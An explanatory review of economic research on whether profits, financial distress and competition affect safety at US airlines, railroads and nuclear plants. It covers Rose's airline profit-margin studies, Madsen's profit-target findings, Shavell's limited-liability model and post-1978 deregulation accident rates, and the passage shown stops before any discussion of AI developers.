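# Profitability, competition and safety in airlines and nuclear power, and what the evidence says about AI developers

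## Why might profits or competitors change how safe a company is?

Economists have studied for decades whether a company's profits, debts and competitors affect how carefully it guards against accidents. Most of the evidence comes from two American industries, airlines and nuclear power. Congress ended federal control over air fares and routes in 1978, and around 2000 about half of the country's nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sell power at market prices. Both times, critics feared that commercial pressure would lead managers to skimp on safety. The same question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but these companies have a far shorter record.

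"Commercial pressure" can refer to profitability, financial distress or competition. Profitability is what a company earns on its sales; airline studies usually measure it by operating margin, which is operating profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. Financial distress means that a company may be unable to pay its debts. Competition depends on how many rivals a company has and how evenly they share the market; economists call a market concentrated when a few companies hold most of it. Weak competition does not guarantee healthy finances. In *Deregulation and Safety* (2003), the transport economist Ian Savage describes American railroads that went bankrupt even though a federal commission controlled prices and entry, because they could not cut prices to compete with trucks, pipelines and barges. Competition tends to lower profits, and low profits can lead to distress, so the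 three often move together in the data, but they affect safety in different ways.

### Cash, debt and future profits

Airlines improve safety by scheduling more maintenance, training crews harder, hiring experienced staff and replacing old aircraft. All of this costs money now, while the accidents it prevents would happen at unknown future dates. A company that cannot borrow easily has to pay out of current cash, and when cash runs short it will be tempted to put off whatever can wait. Savage points out in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that an airline that becomes very careless may have no visible rise in crashes for several years.

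In the 1960s, American railroads let their track decay for lack of money, just as heavier freight cars came into use, and derailments from broken rails rose sharply. Congress loosened price controls in 1976 and 1980, the companies' finances recovered, and spending on track climbed from 1982. By 2003, the rate of accidents from track defects had fallen to a quarter of its 1978 peak. But federal track inspections had increased over much the same years, and Savage concludes that the effects of the money and the inspections can hardly be separated in the data.

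Limited liability can make a company less willing to spend on safety, even when it has the cash, because its owners can lose only what they have put in. The legal economist Steven Shavell modelled this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the harm to outsiders. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)L. A company with assets y smaller than L, if it is indifferent to risk and must pay for any accident it causes, will instead minimise x + p(x)y, because it can't lose more than y. It therefore spends too little on care. It spends less the fewer assets it has, and below some level it spends nothing. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100m of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

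Two of his qualifications matter for regulated industries. First, if a company is liable only when it falls short of a set standard of care, it can avoid liability altogether by meeting the standard, and this may be worthwhile even when its assets are well below L. Second, insurance helps less than one might expect. A poor company has little reason to buy it, since part of the premium covers losses the company would never have paid, and if insurers cannot observe how careful a company is, being insured gives it less reason to be careful.

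As a company approaches bankruptcy, its owners have less to lose. Savage describes an airline in that position spending less on prevention now and relying on bankruptcy to shield it from the cost of crashes later. He also gives a more charitable explanation, in which managers cut costs to keep the company alive until better times. An outside observer would see skipped maintenance in either case, but the remedies differ. A loan would help an airline that wants to do the maintenance but can't afford it, but would do little to change the mind of an owner with nothing at stake.

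An owner's stake in a company includes the profits it would earn by staying in business. Catherine Hausman (2014), an economist who studied American reactors, notes that a nuclear plant, once built, costs much less to run than the fossil-fuel plants it competes with, and so has historically earned large operating profits at market prices. An owner who expects such profits has good reason to protect them. She warns that this may not hold for a plant about to close, whose owner might forgo repairs. The incentive depends on future profits, which an operating margin may not reflect, because it measures a past year and a company with excellent prospects can have a poor year.

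Maintenance that makes a reactor safer may also raise its output by preventing faults that would stop it. Such a fault costs the owner the repair and every day of lost sales. Hausman thinks this gave owners selling at market prices a stronger reason to manage their plants well than utilities had, because regulators let utilities recover their costs through customers' bills. Her argument depends on a strong safety regulator that can shut down plants it judges unsafe, because otherwise an owner could keep a faulty reactor running without losing sales.

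### Customers and rivals

Customers could in principle reward a careful company by paying more. Savage writes an airline's expected safety cost per flight as e(S) + (1 − S)D, where S is the level of safety, e(S) is the cost of prevention and D is the cost to the airline of a crash. A sensible airline raises S at least until the marginal cost of safety equals D, because up to that point safety saves it money. It goes further only if passengers will pay for it or a regulator requires it.

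Passengers can compare fares and legroom but not the risk of a crash, which even safety professionals find hard to estimate. They may recognise a notoriously unsafe airline, but they have little basis for comparing mainstream ones. An airline that spent more on safety than its rivals would therefore struggle to charge higher fares for it, and one that quietly spent less could keep its fares the same.

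Crashes give the public some information about safety, and markets react modestly. Nancy Rose's review of the research, *Fear of Flying?* (1991), cites Borenstein and Zimmerman's estimate that an airline's shares lost about 1.3% on the first trading day after a fatal accident, or about $12m in 1990 dollars. For 13 accidents after deregulation, they also found a loss of bookings worth 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, most of it within two months. That would be a serious penalty of over $100m in revenue for the average accident, but the estimate is imprecise and far exceeds the fall in share value. The clearest market reaction in Rose's review followed the 1979 crash of a DC-10 in Chicago. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about a tenth of its market value in four days and about another tenth when the government grounded the aircraft type. Rose doubts that one can tell how much of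 the loss came from damage to the company's reputation and how much from fear of the regulator.

Competition can make companies more or less safe, depending largely on what customers can see. In the standard theory that Savage sets out, two airlines free to choose both price and safety would do best to offer different levels of safety, because this reduces price competition and some passengers will pay more for the safer airline. The theory assumes that passengers know which airline is safer. When they cannot tell, airlines compete on price and managers look for costs to cut. A head of maintenance who resists a cut will struggle to prove how much risk it adds. Competition also brings in new companies. Some are inexperienced, and a few plan to take their profits and leave before customers find out how they were run.

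### A worked example

In an invented example, a safety measure costs a company $1.5m and cuts the chance of a disaster this year from 2% to 1%. The disaster would cost outsiders $1,000m and end the company, but the owner would lose only the company's future profits. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of what a person would lose in the disaster.

| Situation | Future profits at stake | Owner's expected gain | Owner's cost | Owner's choice | Outsiders' expected gain |
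|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor prospects | $100m | $1m | $1.5m | Declines | $10m |
| Good prospects | $300m | $3m | $1.5m | Buys | $10m |
| Good prospects, and the delay hands a rival business worth $5m | $300m | $3m | $6.5m | Declines | $10m |

The measure is worth $10m to outsiders in every case. With no rival, the owner takes it once future profits exceed $150m. If the delay would lose the company $5m of business to a rival, that threshold rises to $650m. The rival changes the decision without making the company poor, so a study that looked only at profits could miss its effect. The $5m is no great loss to society, because the rival earns it instead.

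Other changes to the example would lead the owner to buy the measure. If it also prevented a stoppage that would have cost $1m in sales, the owner with poor prospects would gain $2m and buy it. An owner who had to pay outsiders in full would gain another $10m and buy it in every row. Requiring the measure by regulation would get the same result without changing anyone's incentives.

### Who regulates airlines and reactors

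Before 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, controlled air fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Airlines could not undercut one another, so they competed on frequent flights, new aircraft and in-flight frills, and some economists thought they provided more quality than passengers wanted to pay for. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed those controls but left safety regulation with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets minimum standards, inspects airlines and can ground aircraft.

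The standards limit how far the incentives described above can reduce safety, though imperfectly. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, observes that market considerations alone determine an airline's safety spending only if the airline would choose to exceed the FAA's minimum. Otherwise, its compliance depends on the cost of following the rules, the chance that inspectors will catch a breach and the size of the penalty.

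Nuclear plants have traditionally been owned by rate-regulated utilities, which are local monopolies whose prices a state commission sets to cover their costs plus an allowed return. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, regulates safety whoever the owner is, and can order a reactor to shut down. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The NRC tightened its rules, and the owners set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, orders for new reactors ended in 1979, and new subsidies in 2005 led to only four more projects. Studies that compare owners therefore mostly look at the same ageing plants under different owners.

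Federal law also limits what those owners stand to lose. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress last extended in 2024, protects the industry against claims from a nuclear accident and sets up no-fault insurance for the public. Each reactor operator had to carry $200m of primary cover, according to Regulation (2002), a magazine of the Cato Institute. For nuclear plants, the gap between harm and penalty in Shavell's model is therefore partly set by law, and Hausman gives this as a reason why they will always need strict safety rules.

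### Measuring safety when disasters are rare

Fatal airline crashes are so rare that it is hard to compare airlines' safety. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, Barnett and Wang (2000) estimate that a passenger who took a random US domestic jet flight every day would go about 19,000 years before dying in a crash. In Rose's sample of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986, the average airline had 0.165 fatal accidents a year, or one in about six years. She treats accidents as a Poisson process, the usual statistical model for rare, independent events. Under that model, an airline with the average rate would have no fatal accidents over five years a little under half the time, and one with double the risk would have none about one time in five. One or two accidents can also distort the figures by making an airline look unusually dangerous.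 In 1981–85, World Airlines had two accidents and a rate above 51 per million departures, while the next-worst airline in Rose's comparison had a rate of 12.5.

Researchers therefore count more frequent events and assume that they rise and fall with the risk of disaster. In aviation, an accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and an incident is a less severe hazardous event. The airlines Rose studied had about three accidents and 87 reported incidents per million departures in the early 1980s. For reactors, the usual proxy is the initiating event, an unplanned shutdown or similar disturbance. Most unplanned outages begin with an emergency shutdown, or scram, and *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains that scrams put extreme stress on equipment and so raise the risk of a serious accident. Hausman also uses fires, serious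 enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses. She presumes that these are correlated with the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly.

Companies report many of these events themselves, and some report more fully than others. Airlines can hardly hide an accident, but whether something counts as an incident is partly a matter of judgement, and Rose suspects that safety-conscious airlines report a larger share of their incidents. If she is right, and the profitable airlines are also the safety-conscious ones, incident counts will make them look less safe than they are and understate the benefit of profit. Air traffic controllers' mistakes also cause many incidents, which are therefore weak evidence of how safe the airline is.

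Counting reactor scrams may change what operators do. The NRC tracks unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, using figures that owners submit under a voluntary programme. The count includes scrams that operators trigger by hand. In 2000 some industry representatives argued that including manual scrams could ["send the wrong message"], because an operator who ought to shut a reactor down might hesitate, knowing that the shutdown would count against the plant. INPO had made a similar complaint about the attention that regulators and the public paid to scrams and forced outages. The NRC tested replacement indicators, decided that they would be less effective and no better at avoiding such side effects, and kept the original. Under guidance from the industry's trade association, NEI (2009), a manual scram at or below 35% power during a normal procedure does not count.

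This kind of hesitation would bias a comparison between owners. A plant that sells at market prices loses revenue whenever it stops, so its operators may have more reason to keep a troubled reactor running. If they did, the plant would have fewer scrams but a higher risk, and it would look safer than it was.

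## Are more profitable airlines safer?

The main evidence that more profitable airlines are safer comes from Rose's 1990 study of 35 large American passenger airlines. She found that, from 1957 to 1986, higher operating margins went with fewer accidents the following year. The link was modest and came mostly from the smaller airlines. Other researchers have since studied debt, credit ratings, fuel prices and airlines outside the United States, and most of them also found more accidents where finances were weak. Peter Madsen, however, found that airlines were most likely to have an accident when their profits were close to what they had recently been earning.

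### Rose's estimate

Eleven of the 35 airlines left the industry before 1986, mostly through mergers, and nine entered scheduled interstate service after 1978. That left Rose with 726 observations, each covering one airline in one year. The average was 1.35 accidents, counting fatal and non-fatal ones together. Her model is

expected accidents = D × exp(a + bM + other terms)

where D is the number of departures in thousands and M is the previous year's operating margin. The exponential keeps the accident rate above zero and makes the coefficient b easy to read. If b were −1, a margin one percentage point higher would go with about 1% fewer accidents.

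The other terms cover the airline's average flight length, its experience measured in total miles flown, the share of its flights that are international, and whether it is an Alaskan airline facing a harsh climate. Each year also has its own term, which accounts for anything that affected all airlines alike, such as new technology, stricter regulation or heavier traffic.

Rose used the previous year's margin because a low margin in the same year could be a result of accidents. An airline that has an accident loses passengers and has to pay damages and repair or replace the aircraft. Cuts in safety spending are also unlikely to cause accidents at once.

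She estimated b at −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. A margin one standard deviation higher in her sample (7.6 percentage points) therefore goes with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42, or one fewer per four million departures.

This effect is small compared with others in the same data. Accident rates were falling by about 7% a year anyway, and a large improvement in an airline's margin was associated with a reduction about equal to one year of that general progress. Airlines whose average flight was 350 miles longer, also one standard deviation, had 28% more accidents. Alaskan airlines had about three and a half times as many accidents as comparable airlines elsewhere.

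The estimate is also imprecise. At 1.8 times its standard error, it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A 95% confidence interval for the effect of those 7.6 points runs from about 14% fewer accidents to slightly more accidents. The link looks stronger for fatal accidents. In her later review, Rose estimates that a margin five points higher reduces fatal accidents by more than 15% and all accidents by about 5%, but the estimate for fatal accidents is based on far fewer events.

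William Evans, working at the same time, studied 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987 and got almost the same coefficient. His estimate was less precise, and he used the current year's margin, which accidents that year may have lowered.

### Could good management explain the link?

Some airlines may have managers who are better at both making money and preventing accidents, so profits and safety would move together even if money had no effect on safety. To test this, Rose added a separate term for each airline (a carrier fixed effect), which meant comparing each airline's more profitable years with its own less profitable ones. If lasting differences in management had produced the link between profits and safety, the estimate should have shrunk or vanished. Instead it became larger and more precise, which Rose took as support for the view that profitability affects safety.

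The test does not account for changes in management over time. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker (2025), in *Flying safe*, studied airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. After controlling for the airlines' financial health, they found fewer accidents under long-serving chief executives and more where directors changed often. An airline with a few years of turmoil in its leadership could lose money and become less safe in the same years, and a carrier fixed effect would not remove that correlation.

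Using last year's margin also doesn't fully rule out the possibility that accidents lower margins, rather than the reverse. Suppose an airline has a fault in its training that lasts for two years and causes an accident in each. The first accident lowers that year's margin, so the low margin appears to predict the second accident. If this happened often, an airline with more accidents than the model predicted in one year would tend to have more than predicted the next year too. Rose found only a weak tendency of this kind, with a correlation coefficient of about 0.08, so such faults probably explain little of her result.

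### Why the link is stronger for smaller airlines

Rose then grouped the airlines by average annual departures. The table shows the differences associated with a margin five percentage points higher in each group, calculated from her coefficients. Both columns compare each airline with its own average.

| Departures a year | Airlines | Change in accidents, 1957–86 | Change in reported incidents, 1981–86 |
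|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | 13% fewer | 19% fewer |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | 9% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Over 225,000 | 6 | 3% fewer, could be chance | 4% more |

The six large airlines were American, Delta, Eastern, Trans World, United and USAir. The small airlines included the Alaskan and Hawaiian carriers and newcomers such as Air Florida, Midway and New York Air.

In her basic model, without carrier fixed effects, Rose could not reject the hypothesis that profit margins matter equally for airlines of every size, so the accident data alone do not prove a difference. She found no link for the largest airlines, with an estimate of almost exactly zero. But the margin of error allows for anything from about 9% fewer to 10% more accidents when margins rise by five points, so the estimate does not rule out a link.

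She offers several reasons why large and small airlines might differ. Large airlines can borrow more easily and have more money of their own, so a bad year need not lead them to cut maintenance. They also fly so much that their accident records are a better measure of their true risk, which makes it harder to let standards slip unnoticed, and the FAA may watch them more closely. Smaller airlines may also have more freedom to vary what they spend.

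Even the "small" airlines in this study were among the larger ones in the industry. Rose left out commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes, because she lacked reliable financial data for them. In her review, Rose says that anecdotal evidence suggests these airlines are quite sensitive to financial pressure.

### What incident reports add and distort

Rose also had incident reports from 26 airlines for 1981 to 1986. Because incidents are much more common than accidents, she could firmly reject the hypothesis that all three size groups respond alike.

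Uneven reporting can badly distort the incident count. According to the model, international flights had only 1% to 5% as many incidents as comparable domestic flights, yet in the accident data they were about a third more dangerous. The FAA probably hears less about incidents outside American airspace. In the mid-1980s, new software also began to report violations of the minimum distance between aircraft automatically, which seems to have raised the number of recorded near-collisions without any change in how often they happened.

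At small and medium airlines, Rose thinks uneven reporting probably makes the link between profit and incidents look weaker than it is. Uneven reporting could also explain the odd result at the largest airlines, where higher profits went with more reported incidents. These airlines may have reported more when they had money to spend on reporting, but the data can't confirm this.

Rose also used the incident data to test other measures of financial health, and the results were unexpected. If shortage of cash were the problem, small airlines with more working capital (short-term assets minus short-term debts) should have had fewer incidents, but they had more. Small airlines also had more incidents when their earnings covered their interest payments more comfortably. Rose calls these results difficult to interpret, and they are a reason for caution about the theory that airlines skimp on safety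 because they run out of cash. She concludes that her evidence fits that theory, but also fits theories based on limited liability and on reputation, and that she cannot tell them apart.

### Earlier studies that found nothing

Economists who studied the question before Rose's 1990 study mostly found no link between profitability and safety. In 1986, Devra Golbe compared 11 trunk airlines, the large carriers that flew the main domestic routes before 1978. Rose reports that the more profitable ones had slightly more accidents in both 1963–66 and 1967–70, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. Golbe also studied the whole industry from 1952 to 1972 and again found a small positive link between profits and accidents that could have been due to chance.

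Rose first studied the question in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (1987) and found a similar answer. She compared the industry's average margin with its accident rate from 1956 to 1984. The accident rate was not higher when profits were low, and if anything it was lower. She then sorted 31 airlines into high-profit and low-profit groups. The high-profit group had significantly fewer accidents in 1965–69 and 1980–83 but significantly more in 1955–59, with no clear difference in the years between.

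Rose's later results suggest why these tests found no clear link between profitability and safety. The industry average gives one observation a year, and most of the flights behind it were by large airlines, which showed no clear link. Golbe's 11 airlines were also large. When Rose split her full sample into shorter periods, the coefficient stayed negative but its standard error doubled, so a small sample could easily miss a real effect of this size. The tests would also have found no clear link if profitability had no effect, so the argument for a real effect rests on Rose's larger sample and the studies that followed.

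The 1987 paper also shows why economists don't judge airlines' safety simply by what they spend on it. Spending depends on how much work a fleet needs as well as how careful the airline is. In five of six periods, airlines that spent less on maintenance per mile had significantly fewer accidents, at between half and two-thirds the rate of the higher spenders. Rose did not conclude that maintenance is dangerous, because international airlines spent heavily on it and also had more accidents, and older aircraft may both need more repairs and be riskier.

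### Debt, credit ratings and newer methods

Operating margin is a flawed measure of financial health because an airline that skimps on safety will have lower costs, and so a higher margin, at least until it has an accident. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2011) reports that Georges Dionne and his co-authors made this objection to Rose's work. The objection is sound, but the flaw would tend to hide her result, because it would make some careless airlines look profitable and so make profitable airlines look more dangerous.

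Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, studied debt instead. In their theory, debt can make an airline more or less safe. It can distort the airline's incentives, because lenders bear part of the loss if things go wrong, but it also affects how efficiently the airline invests. Their estimates suggest that the investment effect outweighs the distorted incentives at airlines in good financial condition, and that the reverse is true at airlines in financial difficulty. Debt may therefore not make a financially healthy airline less safe. This pattern fits the limited-liability argument that owners become careless when they have little left to lose.

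Noronha and Singal (2004) found that airlines with better bond ratings, which are agencies' judgements of how likely a company is to repay its debts, had lower accident rates. One advantage of ratings is that an airline can't improve them by skipping maintenance as easily as it can improve a single year's margin. But the study only compared airlines with one another, and Phillips and Sertsios point out that better-run airlines could have earned both higher ratings and better safety records. Rose's carrier fixed effects were meant to address this problem, so her evidence is stronger on this point, although her measure of financial health is cruder.

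Later papers give opposite accounts of what Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) found about profitability and safety among American airlines. Khadivar and colleagues report that better financial performance went with fewer accidents. *Safety and the Economic and Financial Performance in the Airline Industry* (Kalemba and Campa-Planas, 2019) lists the study among those that found safety falls as profits rise, with a stronger effect at smaller airlines. The first account is more likely to be right, because *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) also cites the study as evidence that financial problems go with more accidents. The disagreement may come from a mix-up over signs, since a negative coefficient on profitability in a model of accidents means that more profitable airlines are safer.

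Pérez Granja, Pérez Sánchez and Pérez Rodríguez (2024), in *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents*, object to the use of the Poisson model in much of this work. The model assumes that the variance of accident counts equals their average. They argue that airline data rarely meet this condition and include too many accident-free years for the model to fit. Rose tested the variance assumption and her accident data met it, so the criticism applies less to her work than to others'.

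Pérez Granja and colleagues used a model that allows for both problems and found that more profitable airlines were less likely to have an accident and that their accidents were less severe. But among airlines that had accidents, the more profitable ones were expected to have more. Profit may therefore do more to keep airlines free of accidents than to reduce the number at airlines that have them, and a single average effect would not show this difference.

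### Accidents near the profit target

Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, when the National Transportation Safety Board recorded 915 accidents. According to Brigham Young University, where he worked, he found that accidents were most likely when an airline's financial performance was very close to its target. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that performance was above or below the target. He found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents from the FAA's records.

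Madsen's explanation is that people take risks to reach a goal, often without realising it, and he doubts that managers consciously trade safety for a profit target. An airline just short of its target can reach it by trimming costs, and one just above can still fall below it. An airline far above its target has no need to take such risks, and one far below would gain little from a small saving.

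The study treats an airline's own recent results as its managers' target, and describes airlines as safest when their results are much better or much worse than that. Managers may have had different goals, such as a figure promised to investors, so the study tests the explanation only indirectly. The accidents also ranged from fatal crashes to an aircraft hit by a baggage cart. Including minor accidents provides more data, but a pattern in minor ground damage may not hold for crashes.

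Madsen's results are hard to dismiss as chance in a small sample, because the study rests on a similar amount of evidence to Rose's, which covers about 980 accidents. The two studies agree about airlines doing unusually well but disagree about those doing unusually badly.

The table applies Rose's basic coefficient and Madsen's pattern to a good year and a bad year for an airline that normally earns a 5% margin. It treats Madsen's 10% as ten percentage points.

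| This year's margin | Accident risk on Rose's estimate | Accident risk on Madsen's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9% lower | 7% lower |
| 5% | Normal | Normal, and at its highest |
| −5% | 10% higher | 7% lower |

Both findings could still hold, because Rose and Madsen compare an airline's results with different baselines. Rose's model with carrier fixed effects uses the airline's average over up to 30 years, and Madsen uses its recent results. If an airline's margin fell from 8% to −2% over ten years, one point a year, each year's result would be close to its recent ones, so on Madsen's pattern the airline would stay near the peak of risk. By the end, its margin would also be far below its long-run average, so on Rose's estimate its risk would have risen.

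They can't both be right about a sudden collapse in profits, at least for the same kind of airline in the same period. Madsen's explanation might apply only where the FAA's minimum standards are high enough to stop an airline in financial trouble from cutting much, which may have been more often the case in 2000 than in 1960. Airlines whose profits collapse might also attract more inspectors, or fly their routes less intensively. These are guesses, and neither study settles the matter.

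Madsen's pattern could also explain why earlier results conflicted. If risk peaks in the middle, the slope of a straight line fitted to the data depends on which side of the peak most of the airlines are. Safety would appear to improve with profit in a sample of airlines doing well, worsen with profit in a sample of struggling ones, and have no relationship to profit in a balanced sample. BYU notes that Madsen expects the same pattern in nuclear power, mining and shipping, though he examined no data from them.

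### What happens in financial distress

A year of poor profits is much less serious than a risk of bankruptcy, and the best evidence on airlines at risk of bankruptcy concerns service quality. Phillips and Sertsios measured quality by mishandled baggage and late flights. They measured distress by the probability that an airline would default on its debts, estimated with a standard method from finance. Quality fell as default became more likely, but was higher in bankruptcy than in distress. Fares fell in distress and fell further in bankruptcy.

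Poor service might cause financial trouble as well as result from it, since passengers leave an airline that loses their bags. To account for this, Phillips and Sertsios predicted an airline's financial condition from the share of its assets that are tangible, such as aircraft. They assumed that share affects how an airline can borrow but has no direct effect on whether bags arrive. They also compared flights by the same airline on the same route over time and got the same results for punctuality, the only measure available at that level of detail.

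Phillips and Sertsios draw their explanation from a model by Vojislav Maksimovic and Sheridan Titman. Passengers cannot judge a flight's quality when they buy the ticket, so an airline that cuts quality earns more until passengers find out. They describe this as "taking an involuntary loan from consumers". The airline can rebuild its reputation if business recovers, but if the airline fails, its creditors lose the most from the damage to its reputation.

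Under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, a company keeps operating while it reorganises. It can defer payments to most creditors and take on new loans that rank ahead of old ones. Its managers, who want to keep running it afterwards, also have to convince a judge that it has a future. Bankruptcy therefore both supplies cash and makes managers look further ahead, so we can't tell from the recovery in quality whether the problem had been a lack of cash or short-sighted managers.

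Baggage handling is an imperfect guide to safety. Passengers notice lost bags but not a postponed inspection, so a distressed airline may have more to gain from cutting safety than from cutting baggage handling, and a bankrupt one may have less reason to restore safety. However, the FAA's minimum standards limit cuts to maintenance and training but not to baggage staff. The study is good evidence that airlines in distress cut quality where they can, but how much they cut safety depends on how well the rules work.

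### Fuel prices and interest rates

Rising fuel prices are a useful test of whether profits affect safety, because airlines cannot control them and they reduce profits regardless of how well an airline is run. Stamolampros counted accidents and serious incidents at large American carriers each month from June 1990 to December 2014, leaving out the attacks of 11 September 2001. There were 1,628 in total, with a median of five a month.

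He compared each month's accident count with economic conditions three months earlier, controlling for the number and length of flights, and found that a 10% rise in the price of jet fuel was associated with 8% to 9% more accidents. At the median, that is nearly one more accident every two months. Accidents also rose after increases in interest rates and stock-market volatility, which make it harder or more expensive for airlines to raise money. He found no clear link with industrial production. More concentrated markets seemed to have fewer accidents, but that result was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

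The fuel effect seems too large to work through profits alone. Fuel makes up 20% to 30% of airlines' operating costs, so a 10% rise in its price adds 2% to 3% to costs and takes two or three points off the margin if fares stay the same. Rose's basic coefficient implies that this would raise accidents by 2% or 3%, not 8% or 9%. The effect would also have to appear within three months, across a sector where large airlines do most of the flying. Stamolampros suggests that airlines may also carry less reserve fuel when it is expensive, leaving pilots fewer options in an emergency. That would be a response to cost, but a different one from neglecting maintenance.

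There is also a statistical reason to doubt the fuel result, which is significant only when the model uses a three-month delay. The results for interest rates and volatility hold with other delays too. A finding that depends on one choice of delay is more likely to be due to chance, so these two results deserve more weight than the headline figure for fuel.

Stamolampros also asked whether the economy affected accidents through managers' decisions or through stress on staff. He used violations of workplace health and safety rules as a sign of managers' choices, and staff reviews on Glassdoor as a sign of morale. Violations rose when fuel prices and interest rates did. They also helped to explain accidents, while the reviews did not.

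He concluded that managers' decisions were the more likely channel. But he had 286 months of data on violations and only 80 on reviews, which made an effect easier to find for violations. Workplace violations concern the protection of staff, so they are an indirect sign of flight safety. His method also assumes that fuel prices affect accidents only through the decisions that violations reflect, and his own suggestion about reserve fuel casts doubt on that.

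### Airlines outside the United States

Almost all of these studies use American airlines, which operate under one regulator. Elsewhere the rules and their enforcement vary, and poor countries may have both financially weak airlines and poor airports. Khadivar and colleagues found that airlines had better safety records where laws were stricter, enforcement was stronger and air transport infrastructure was better. Researchers who ignored these differences could mistake the effects of regulation and infrastructure for effects of an airline's finances.

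According to Khadivar and colleagues, Fardnia and co-authors (2020) found that profitable airlines had significantly fewer accidents between 1990 and 2009. Khadivar's later study also examined the quality of management, and found that airlines had more accidents when their directors were less qualified or sat on too many other boards. *Air accidents are more common among unprofitable and poorly managed airlines* (2024), a summary from Concordia University, where Fardnia works, links accidents to both factors in its title. The international evidence therefore supports a link between profit and safety, but also suggests that some of the apparent effect of profit may come from the quality of management.

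Kalemba and Campa-Planas tested whether safer airlines go on to earn more. They compared 45 international airlines' scores on a commercial safety index with their return on investment a year later, using data from 2011 to 2015, and found no significant effect. If safety does little for profits, reverse causation is less likely to explain Rose's link, but this test is weak. The sample came from the 60 airlines with the best safety scores, which left out most of the variation in safety, and the index changes slowly because it counts accidents from up to 30 years earlier.

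Kalemba and Campa-Planas found that safer airlines had higher revenues, by a margin unlikely to be chance. But the safety index they used also takes into account the passenger-kilometres an airline has flown, so large airlines with high revenues may score better partly because of how the index is built. They controlled for passenger numbers, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### Where inspectors should look

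Several of these researchers give regulators conflicting advice based on their results. Rose suggested that the FAA could use the strength of the link at small and medium airlines to decide where to send extra inspectors. BYU reports that Madsen would have regulators concentrate on airlines performing close to their financial goals. Stamolampros recommends tighter checks on all airlines when fuel prices rise or markets are uncertain, and suggests that regulators consider minimum levels of fuel hedging (fixing the price of fuel in advance). Khadivar and colleagues would have regulators supervise badly governed airlines more closely.

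An airline whose margin had just dropped from 5% to −5% would go to the top of an inspection list based on Rose's estimate and towards the bottom of one based on Madsen's. If inspectors had to choose, the evidence from distressed airlines favours watching it. Dionne and his co-authors found the worst incentives at airlines in difficulty, and baggage handling and punctuality got worse as airlines came closer to default. An unnecessary inspection also does far less harm than a crash.

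An early analysis compared airlines' finances with their results in the FAA's 1984 national inspection programme. Airlines with weaker finances did somewhat worse, but Rose criticised the analysis because it did not control for anything else that might affect the results.

Inspections also make the accident record harder to interpret. If regulators already inspect struggling airlines more closely, those airlines will have fewer accidents than they would otherwise, and researchers will find a weak link between finances and safety. Stopping the extra inspections because the link looks weak could then increase accidents.

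## Did competition after 1978 make flying more dangerous?

Critics of airline deregulation feared that price wars would lead airlines to spend less on maintenance and training. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) describes two further worries, that inexperienced companies would enter the industry and that extra flights would crowd the airports and cause collisions. Flying kept getting safer after 1978, as it had for decades. Most tests find that deregulation did not interrupt the trend, although some new airlines and many small commuter airlines had worse records than the established jet airlines. The studies of deregulation do not show whether an airline with few rivals is safer than one with many.

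### Accident rates before and after

| Period | Flights covered | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–78 | Scheduled, large airlines | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 1979–90 | Scheduled, large airlines | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1983–2000 | All, large airlines | 0.25 | 0.030 |
| 2001–17 | All, large airlines | 0.18 | 0.006 |

The figures for 1975–90 are averages calculated from the yearly counts in *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1975-1996*. The later figures come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American crashes, as reported in AVweb's *NTSB: Part 121 Fatality Rates Down* and AeroSafety World's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020).

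Nobody died aboard a major American airline's scheduled flights in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet. Worldwide, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–25, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–16.

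Most accidents happen during take-off or landing, so researchers usually prefer to count them per departure, and that measure shows less improvement. Large airlines had 2.98 accidents per million departures in 1992–96. The Flight Safety Foundation gives a rate equivalent to 3.11 for 2014, when none of the 28 accidents was fatal. These are only two points, and the "large airline" category expanded in between to include many smaller operators. But they suggest that flying has become safer since the 1990s mainly because fewer accidents are deadly, while the number of accidents per flight has hardly changed. The rate per hour fell partly because flights got longer.

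### What would have happened without deregulation?

McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, calculates that major domestic airlines averaged 46.5 accidents a year from 1955 to 1977 and 21.6 a year from 1978 to 1990, even though traffic had grown enormously. This drop doesn't show that deregulation made flying safer, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the old controls had stayed. McKenzie's baseline also goes back to the propeller age, which would make almost any later period look safe, and he is an economist who favours deregulation.

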